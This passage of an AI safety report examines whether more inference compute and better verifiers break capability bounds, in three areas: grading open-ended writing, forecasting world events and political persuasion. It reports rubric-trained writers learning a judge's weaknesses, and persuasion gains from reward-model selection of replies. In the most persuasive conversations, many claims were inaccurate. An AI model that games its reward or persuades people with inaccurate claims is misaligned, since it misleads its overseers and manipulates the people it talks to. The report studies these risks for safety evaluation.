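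For example, in 100 evaluations of one pair of solutions to a database task, the standard judge picked the correct solution 12 times and called a tie the other 88 times. Settling the ties by coin flip would have raised the number of correct picks to about 56. The finer scale produced no ties and ranked the correct solution higher 77 times.

Kwok and colleagues used the method to choose among five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded 92.1 percent of the time. The chosen attempt succeeded 86.5 percent of the time, so the verifier captured 38 percent of the headroom. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it captured 25 percent. These results set records, but most of the headroom remained. The other tests covered robot videos and medical record systems. Kwok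 and colleagues call the framework general-purpose, but none of their benchmarks involves open-ended writing.

Repetition has a limit that the Thomson report's definitions make easy to see. Chen, Parker and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio for a judge as the spread of its average scores across replies to a prompt, divided by the spread of its scores when it grades the same reply again. Write *c* for the correlation between the judge's average scores and expert opinion, and *J* for the number of times it scores each reply. If the noise is independent from call to call, it follows that

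$$r = c \cdot \frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{\text{SNR}^2 + 1/J}}$$

For a judge with *c* = 0.3 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, one call gives *r* = 0.21 and sixteen calls give 0.29. Even a thousand calls would not take *r* past 0.3, because more judging removes the noise but doesn't change *c*. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore use the ratio only to discard noisy judges before asking experts about the rest. A judge that always prefers longer replies would have a very good ratio and pass this first test.

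Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured the same limit directly. They had models grade their own solutions and looked at pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. If *p* is the chance that the grader ranks such a pair the wrong way round, the error splits into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is squared bias, which disappears only when the grader becomes right, and the second is variance, which disappears when the grader becomes consistent. Averaging many gradings tends to push the grader's error rate toward 0 percent on a pair it gets wrong 30 percent of the time, and toward 100 percent on a pair it gets wrong 70 percent of the time.

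Buvanesh and colleagues had two open models grade pools of 128 solutions to competition mathematics, programming problems and puzzles. Extra grading reduced the variance, but the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that bias would make up 91 to 99 percent of the remaining error as grading compute grew. Their method scores random groups of four candidates together and averages over several shuffles. It improved on earlier methods, but the accuracy of the chosen solution still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the chance that the pool contained a correct one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, and eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the gap was 9 points. All of these tasks have definite answers. A grader of essays has at least as much opportunity for systematic error, though Buvanesh and colleagues did not measure it.

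Two results suggest ways past the limit. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues replaced a model's judgement of its own work with another model's, and the bias fell. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tests attempts instead of only reading them. One set of agents turns the task into a list of required conditions without seeing the candidate's own account of its work, and other agents test those conditions by running programs and inspecting files. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some of five attempts had passed and others had failed, the verifier ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method using the same underlying model. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed.

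A verifier of this kind can check the citations and dates in an essay, but it has no test to run for whether the essay is good.

Verifiers built for writing exist. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter reward model to judge how well a text meets detailed requirements. On one of its three measures, this model scores 78.0 and human annotators score 79.4, while two general reward models, one of which Ma and colleagues also tested, score 32.9 and 45.3. An ordinary 72-billion-parameter model scores 78.7 as a judge without special training. General reward models are therefore easy to outperform, and an attacker could do so with an existing model.

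Meeting requirements is the easier part of writing to check, however, and figures like these can also overstate a verifier's accuracy in another way. In Ahmed and Elafifi's study, the judge model's ranking of 100 open-ended answers correlated at 0.79 with that of two human readers, who agreed with each other slightly less. But they chose those answers to cover the whole range of scores, and it is easy to tell a terrible answer to one question from an excellent answer to another. The *r* in the selection formula is the correlation for near-identical drafts responding to a single prompt, which will usually be lower.

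### Training against a rubric

A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Selection doesn't change the model, so it requires generating a new pool of candidates for every prompt, while training uses its compute once and improves the average answer. Training also exploits the verifier's mistakes far more than selection does, because the model keeps shifting toward whatever scored well.

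A model can learn to score well on a rubric without writing much better fiction. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an existing method in which a judge scores each story against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria such as a clear plot structure. The reward rose steadily to nearly its maximum. But on a separate fiction benchmark, the trained model's win rate against the original was erratic and stopped improving after a few hundred steps, at around 55 to 65 percent. The stories had begun to repeat phrases, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

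They then trained several models, each on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality rose only until about step 100 and then declined. This is strong evidence that a rising reward on hard-to-check tasks does not establish rising quality, and it weakens the case of developers who claim progress as much as that of people who fear it.

Motwani and colleagues change the reward before the model can exploit it. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, and a story's reward on a criterion is the fraction of the other stories it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs,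 and overall they preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons.

If story quality is normally distributed with the same spread before and after training, a win rate of 70.5 percent means that average quality rose by about 0.76*s*. Choosing the best of 16 stories would give the same gain if *r* were about 0.43. The training relied only on the small model's own ability to compare two stories, without a stronger model, human labels or new data.

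The size of the improvement is less certain than its existence. On a second benchmark, the trained model's win rate over the original was 69 percent with GPT-5.2 as the judge but 59 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, which also gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the original. The win rate on that benchmark also varied with the order of the criteria, from 51 to 72 percent across three random orders. Most of the benefit on the first benchmark seems to come from the pairwise comparisons, since training with those and a fixed rubric reached 69.6 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for the full method.

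*Writer-R1* (2026) instead derives new rubrics during training. Two small models gained 0.182 and 0.158 on WritingBench, a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, and overtook much larger ones. On HelloBench, a test of long texts, they gained only 0.059 and 0.051. The scales may not be comparable, but one would expect a smaller gain on HelloBench if some of the WritingBench gain came from learning what a particular kind of grader scores highly.

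### How long the flatness lasts

A developer who finds that choosing among 64 drafts is hardly better than taking one has measured the product *r* × *s* × *m*ₙ, and some of these factors are easier for someone else to change than others. The correlation *r* depends on the verifier, which a user can replace in an afternoon. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model for the long answers with fewer than a thousand prompts per dataset. The spread *s* depends on the model, but a user with access to the weights can go back to the base version or train the model for variety. No one can change how *m*ₙ grows with the number of drafts, and it grows so slowly that a perfect verifier choosing among a million drafts would gain just under 5*s*.

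That suggests a sounder argument for a bound than the flat curve. The developer would estimate the average quality and the spread, *s*, and assume a perfect verifier (*r* = 1). If the average plus 5*s* is still below the danger level, better verification could not break the bound through selection alone. The argument would still have to address quality with a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, scaffolds that revise a draft repeatedly instead of choosing once, and training that raises the average. It also needs a trustworthy measurement of *s*, so the developer has to pay for careful human readers at least once. Passing this test is much stronger evidence for a bound than a curve that was flat because a poor reward model chose the answers.

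Buvanesh and colleagues found a case where adding computation without a selector lowered accuracy. They studied a common procedure in which a model repeatedly reads several of its earlier solutions and writes improved ones. On programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 used about 16 times as much computation and lowered the final accuracy by 6 points, partly because bad patterns spread from one round to the next. When they scored the solutions after each round and discarded the worse half, accuracy rose with the size of the pool. An evaluator who had tested only the version without selection would have concluded that more computation reduces accuracy.

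None of this makes a good verifier for fuzzy work inevitable. Motwani and colleagues note that even expert readers of creative writing agree only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Putting more effort into judging runs into bias, and training against a judge teaches the model the judge's weaknesses. Selection improved most where Ma and colleagues could train on what each user had written. Many open-ended tasks have no such record, and someone would have to create it by asking people for one judgement at a time. A safety case can reasonably count the need to collect these judgements as an obstacle, provided it also identifies who might already have the records.

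## Forecasting: from trailing the best humans to likely parity

Forecasts can be scored without a panel of readers once the outcomes are known. But the scores come too late to help someone choosing today among ten forecasts of next spring's election. This combination made forecasting look like a promising domain for a capability bound, and in 2025 a developer could have supported one with respectable evidence.

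A developer might want such a bound because good forecasts would also help hostile states and market manipulators. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, from October 2026, mentions warnings about what could happen if Russia or China built better systems. The bound could have been that no AI system would forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters before the end of 2026.

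Direct evidence supported the bound. In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. It found the professionals far ahead (p = 0.00001) and saw no clear trend in the bots' results over four quarters. The gains from extra computation also seemed to run out quickly. Yet the bound had probably failed by July 2026, so forecasting offers a rare chance to see which premise was wrong.

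### The Brier score and ForecastBench

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *n* questions it is the average:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the candidate wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the candidate's chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 90 percent scores 0.25.

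The benchmark ForecastBench poses 500 new questions every two weeks about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. A program generates half of the questions from data series, for example whether expected inflation will have risen by a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, such as a clash between India and Pakistan. Because forecasters answer different sets of questions, the published scores are adjusted for question difficulty.

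*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports a score of 0.081 on this benchmark for superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model. Someone who always says 50 percent would score 0.25. GPT-4.5 had covered 60 percent of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score of 0, and the superforecasters had covered 68 percent.

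### Why averaging levels off

The simplest way to spend more inference compute on a forecast is to make several independent ones and average them. Let *q* be the chance of the event given everything a forecaster could have known at the time. Suppose that separate runs of a model give forecasts with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that the runs deviate from *μ* independently. The expected Brier score of the average of *k* runs is then

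$$q(1-q) + (\mu - q)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

The first term is uncertainty in the world, the second is error that all the runs share, and the third is noise between runs. Averaging more runs reduces only the noise, as with repeated grading. If *q* is 0.8 and the runs average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected score is 0.210 for one run, 0.201 for the average of ten, and 0.200 for the average of infinitely many. Five runs already remove 80 percent of the noise, whatever its size, so the curve has to flatten early. If every run relies on the same outdated article, averaging won't correct the resulting error.

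Alur, Stadie and colleagues measured such a curve in *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025). Their system, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, runs ten agents that each search the news separately and give a probability. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, scores improved sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to 15.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single one. By the formula, noise made up about 0.0047 of the single forecast's score, so averaging more runs would not lower the score below roughly 0.1135. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions. A developer who had measured only this curve could have argued that the system would remain worse than the best humans even with unlimited sampling.

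Alur and colleagues got past that limit in the same report, without sampling more forecasts.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast (two measurements) | 0.1182 and 0.1199 |
| A language model picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |
| A language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor agent runs further searches | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |
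| Complete system, with statistical correction | 0.1076 |

Picking the best of the ten was hardly better than taking one at random. In the selection formula for open-ended writing, the judge's *r* was close to zero. The supervisor agent did better because it brought in new information. It looks for points on which the ten agents disagree, runs searches to settle them (for instance, it might look up how often similar events happen), and replaces the average only when it has high confidence in the change. Unlike averaging, such searches can reduce the error that the agents share.

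The statistical correction takes almost no computation. Language models give probabilities too close to 50 percent, so the system multiplies the log odds by √3, a value from earlier research. This moves a forecast of 60 percent to 67 and one of 85 percent to 95. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the human forecasts, and their system stayed ahead even with the multiplier that worked best for the superforecasters.

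Search mattered more than any way of combining forecasts. Without search, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.1230. Search made a far larger difference on 64 live market questions, where the score was 0.1002 with it and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than always forecasting 50 percent. Earlier researchers had found that search didn't help. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude search, with a few fixed queries and no follow-up, and partly to prompts that already contained market prices, which summarise much of the news. An evaluator who relied on those earlier results would have left out search, the most valuable tool available.

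The system's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The main test was also retrospective, so search results could reveal outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of the search results leaked outcomes in this way. Removing everything their detector flagged changed the score by less than 0.2 percent, so leakage probably explains little of the result.

### More effort or a better procedure

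Longer reasoning gives a second kind of scaling curve. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator that replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. An agent answers 330 questions, can search millions of articles published up to the simulated date, and can revise each forecast until the event occurs. The questions list no options, so the agent has to name the possible outcomes and divide its probability among them. The best agent, GPT 5.5, ranked the right outcome first about 25 percent of the time.

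Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five reasoning settings. Accuracy rose with effort up to "high", where the model made many more tool calls, but the top setting did not improve it further. This is a plateau only in a limited sense, since it consists of one step at the end of one curve. The settings are also labels rather than token budgets, so they can't be used to calculate a slope of accuracy against compute.

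Other changes still affected the score at the top setting. When the model worked through the simulation, updating its old forecasts as news arrived, it reached 24.8 percent. When it answered each question separately, one day before the answer came out and with no earlier forecast to update, it reached 31.2 percent. Allowing only one search per question halved that score. Earlier forecasts can badly hurt agents' performance. When Goel and colleagues started several agents from the weakest one's forecasts, none reached even the score for making no prediction. The procedure itself therefore reduced accuracy, and longer thinking did not make up the loss.

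A better procedure can also make the effort curve flatter. An ordinary search agent reads articles, weighs them in prose and then states a number. In September 2026, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, described a scaffold that makes the agent derive the number. The agent first chooses a quantitative model and calculates a base probability. For a question about a share price, it usually assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of the price and looks up how much the price tends to move. It then lists relevant facts that the model leaves out, checks that they don't overlap, and gives each one a multiplier for the odds:

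$$\text{odds} = \text{odds}_0 \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

A base probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. If a favourable announcement doubles the odds and a weak market multiplies them by 0.8, the odds become 0.4, or a probability of about 29 percent.

Cao and colleagues compared this scaffold with plain search on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort. The scaffold had the better Brier score at every level. Plain search became much worse at low effort, while the scaffold remained comparatively stable. The scaffold also made fewer searches at medium and high effort. The more capable system therefore gained less from extra effort, partly because its procedure already provided what would otherwise have required more effort.

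In the larger Polymarket comparison, the scaffold improved GPT-5.4's score from 0.1342 to 0.1225. With the scaffold, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1270, better than the full model with plain search.

### When the bound would have failed

The October 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues also found that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. It projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A developer who used the early end of that interval as the expiry date for the bound would have had to withdraw it within about two months.

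In Metaculus's own series, the bots had seemed to be falling further behind the Pros. The bot team's score against the Pros, where zero means equal accuracy, went from −8.9 at the end of 2024 to −17.7 and then −20.03 in the first half of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced that humans still led and that AI systems might pass the Pros by mid-2027. A new tournament was already under way, for which Metaculus reported 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus later put the bot team's score in that tournament at −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap had almost closed in a year.

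The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), so the evidence fits equality better than superiority.

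AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition that ended in September 2026 and drew hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power. The bot beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. A safety case that considers only well-funded adversaries would not have covered this developer.

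The most recent comparison is close to a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 against the Pros (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored lower, at −12.08.

The burden of proof lies with the developer, and by that standard the bound lost its support in spring 2026, when the Pros' lead over AI systems on Metaculus became too small to distinguish from chance. The Pros are still nominally ahead, and nobody has demonstrated that AI systems forecast better than the best humans, so the bound would not yet have failed if failure required such a demonstration.

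The premise about small returns may have been true throughout, while the methods and the models changed. At inference time, Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning before giving a final answer. The AIA Forecaster gives some idea of how much such methods can contribute. The best ready-made model that Alur and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.1221 on ForecastBench and needed to improve by 0.0111 to match the superforecasters. The complete AIA Forecaster was 0.0145 better than o3.

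Better underlying models also contributed, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't separate the two effects. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts the view, held a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best humans, and mainly credits their improved reasoning. de Neufville works with a forecasting start-up and so has an interest in this conclusion, but reaching it meant admitting a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. If that is right, an evaluator who tested only the bare model would have noticed about six months late that the bound had failed.

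### What parity leaves out

The human scores on ForecastBench date from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered once. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. It also argues that the questions are too easy to look up. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but its criticism of the baseline is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results also show near-equality, and the objection to the baseline applies less to them because current Pros took part each season. The Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence, since its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

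Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that a forecaster who simply resubmitted the price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's 100-point index. ForecastBench's baseline models score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 percent scores 50. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for multiple testing.

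This undermines the results for ordinary models more than the claim of parity, because superforecasters saw the prices too. They scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Both scores are higher than the score for pure copying, so copying alone can't explain why they are similar.

A system's ability to forecast when no market exists, as when someone plans an operation in secret, matters more for a safety case. Alur and colleagues tested search agents on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, withholding the price and blocking access to the main prediction markets. The agents scored 0.085 and the market scored 0.096 (lower is better). On the harder set of 1,610 questions from busier markets, their system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106. In a *Financial Times* test cited by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, but it relied heavily on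 market-based trackers. So the best systems can forecast without a price to copy, but probably not as well as a busy market.

Some kinds of question remain harder for AI systems. A conditional forecast asks how likely one event is if another happens, for example how likely crime is to fall if a new law passes. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that the staff still think them weaker than top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder, because whatever leads to a law being passed may also be what later reduces crime. There is almost no evidence about how well AI systems forecast years ahead, since competent ones haven't existed for long enough.

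A developer could therefore fall back on a narrower bound that covers only conditional forecasts several years ahead. These are arguably closer to what a dangerous planner needs than most questions on ForecastBench. But the long-range part of the bound would be based mostly on a lack of tests, which is weak evidence about ability.

Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. A developer who relied on forecasters to set the expiry date of a capability bound would tend to set it too late.

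### Past events as a verifier

A developer can test a forecasting agent without waiting for an outcome by giving it only the news up to some earlier date and asking about something that has since happened. The developer can then rerun the agent on the same questions with different instructions or data, which wouldn't work with a human forecaster, who would remember the outcomes. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting start-ups routinely run and rerun their bots this way.

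*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is a public environment for training forecasting agents. It contains 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. At each of several past dates, an agent can search the articles available by then, run calculations and submit a forecast. All the training events closed before the evaluation events began.

To test whether the environment could improve a model, Ye and colleagues recorded a 235-billion-parameter model researching 1,028 of the training events and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the recordings. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749. These scores are high because most questions have several options and the measure sums the squared errors across them. Dividing the probability evenly among the options scores 0.771, so the model went from worse than an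 even split to slightly better. After training, it also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4. The experiment shows that a weak forecaster can learn a stronger one's research habits. Rewarding a model directly for accurate forecasts, which the environment allows, would better test what a model can learn from past outcomes.

Replay has limits that a safety case could count as obstacles. If an event is in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the outcome, so each new model leaves fewer usable events. Search tools can leak later news, which is why Goel and colleagues built an offline archive. A replay also can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is getting around that with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and continue with one thing changed. Simulated businesses allow similar experiments.

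For numerical series such as sales or server load, the verifier can come from the series itself. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) take a trained forecasting model and, without changing it, have it forecast from many versions of a series' history, such as one without the oldest half or one without the seasonal pattern. They test each version on earlier stretches of data where the continuation is already known. They then average the original forecast with the forecasts from up to three versions that did better than the unaltered history in these tests.

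The method reduced forecasting error by 0.5 to 5.9 percent for all four models on all three benchmarks. The improvement depended on how the versions were chosen. For one of the models, picking them at random from the same pool raised the error by 4.8 percent, while picking them by past performance lowered it by 1.0 percent with the same computation.

Choudhry and colleagues also compared their method with choosing the best version for each forecast after seeing the outcome. On the data sets where they could make this comparison, their method reduced a measure of error in the whole forecast distribution by 0.4 to 1.3 percent, while choosing with hindsight would have reduced it by 17 to 19 percent.

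Part of that difference comes from knowing the outcome and is not headroom. For example, if two forecasts give a fair coin a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads, someone who picks the better one after the toss always scores 0.16, while the best possible forecast made beforehand scores 0.25. No verifier working before the toss could obtain that improvement.

### The limit set by the world

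The coin's 0.25 is the term *q*(1 − *q*) in the averaging formula. This term is 0.09 for an event with a 90 percent chance and 0.25 for one with a 50 percent chance, and no scaffold, verifier or training run can reduce it without new information. A bound that rested on this term would avoid the weaknesses of the 2025 bound, which depended on nobody finding a better method. Weather is the standard example. The Hindustan Times notes that forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

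For most world events, though, nobody knows where that limit lies. Superforecasters are only the best human forecasters measured so far, and a system could pass them and keep improving. The limit also moves when someone obtains new information. The start-up Mantic, for instance, gives its system specialised paywalled data, and a government could also use secret intelligence.

Comparing methods on the same questions gives some evidence of where the limit is. On Polymarket sports questions, GPT-5.4 with plain search scored 0.2538, the market 0.2540 and Cao and colleagues' scaffold 0.2517. All three are about as good as always saying 50 percent, as one would expect if the outcomes were close to coin tosses. On cryptocurrency questions, plain search scored 0.1599 and the market 0.1582, but the scaffold reached 0.1257. Before the scaffold existed, the agreement between plain search and the market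 would have looked like a limit in both cases. Even the apparent limit on sports questions may not generalise, because the scaffold improved the sports score from 0.2258 to 0.2119 on Kalshi, another prediction market.

A well-established limit on accuracy would not settle whether a forecaster is dangerous, because the advantage in a contest comes from being better informed than the other side. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck may have played a large part. But a trader can make money this way with imperfect forecasts, as long as they are better than those of the people on the other side of the bet.

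## Persuasion: small gains from model size, larger gains from training

Forecasters only have to wait for their scores, but researchers who test persuasive messages have to pay for surveys large enough to detect small differences. Suppose final opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for initial opinions. Researchers would then need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of a persuader. Paying participants in both groups £12 an hour for a 14-minute conversation would cost almost £9,000. Nobody can run that check on every reply a model drafts, so one might expect drafting extra replies to do little for persuasion.

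An early result also seemed to support a bound. In a paper released in 2024 and later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the persuasiveness of single political messages showed diminishing returns to model size. A developer could have inferred that the next, larger model's messages would be hardly more persuasive than the current one's.

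Model size is different from inference compute, however. The result about size is relevant to how persuasive future models will be, but a developer can't use it to work out what a rich user could get out of an existing model.

### What made models more persuasive

The same group then tested model size alongside other factors, this time in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, and the version accepted by *Science* gives the number of individuals as 42,357.

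Adults in the UK each rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model, and rated the stance again. The researchers had told the model which way to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final opinions, in points on the same scale. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 stances.

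| Change | Gain (points) | Starting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same estimated size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
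| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Persuasiveness rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better. As on AISI's cyber tasks, each additional unit of compute adds less, but performance keeps rising. Among commercial models, the slope was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 1.9. That interval is too wide to establish a plateau at the frontier, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of size because each company trained its models in its own way.

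Differences in post-training seem to matter more than model size. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than every other strategy, including storytelling. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion on average. Personal information in the prompt or the training data helped little. In a smaller experiment, Argyle et al. (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages. They found little benefit from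 interaction too, but the much larger samples here contradict that result.

To estimate the factors' combined effect, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and it was 26.5 among participants who initially opposed the stance. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, though the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

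A developer who had extrapolated from how the persuasiveness of single messages grew with model size would have missed most of these gains. That trend may have been right for single messages, but conversation, prompts and post-training each moved opinion more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

### Twelve drafts of every reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues classify the reward model as persuasion post-training, but it does not change the persuading model's weights. The method is best-of-n sampling with a verifier trained on human data, so its result is the most relevant in the study for a bound on inference compute.

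A copy of GPT-4o was fine-tuned to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a participant's belief would change. Its training data were 56,283 persuasive conversations for which that change was known. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted change.

This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Once somebody had trained the selector, an attacker with a modest computer could therefore match a model that had recently been at the frontier.

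The gain was much smaller on commercial models. It was indistinguishable from zero in the second experiment, which used 12 candidates, and 0.8 points in the third, which used 20. The extra candidates can explain little of that difference, because going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only about 15 percent under the selection formula for open-ended writing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that commercial models may produce more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from (a small *s* in the formula).

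If so, the design partly explains the flatness. All the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A selector choosing between a statistic, a story and a question would have more variety, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues regard their result as a likely lower bound.

For the open models, the formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from more sampling. If the gain over a whole conversation grows in proportion to *m*ₙ, sampling a hundred candidates per turn instead of 12 would raise it from 2.3 points to about 3.6, so more than eight times the sampling would add 1.3 points. A better selector could add more without more sampling, but nobody has published an estimate of the current selector's *r*, which would show how much it could improve.

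The expensive part of training a persuasive model is collecting data on what changed people's minds. AISI, which funded a later study by many of the same researchers, withholds most of that study's transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts annotated with persuasion outcomes to train persuasive models. A safety case can count this as an obstacle, but it does less to stop a company that runs a popular chatbot and can survey its own users.

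Results conflict on whether training the persuading model itself makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on more than 9,000 highly persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain. In that study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, some of them written by an eight-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments added 0.30 standard deviations of attitude change over the previous stage. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03.

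The previous stage had trained the model on conspiracy websites, though, so some of the 0.30 may be recovery from bad training. The experiment also included GPT-4, whose texts moved readers no more than a neutral text did. That result alone would support an inability argument for GPT-4, but Dalmiere and colleagues also cite an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information, had a 64 percent success rate in conversation.

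### Few direct tests of inference compute

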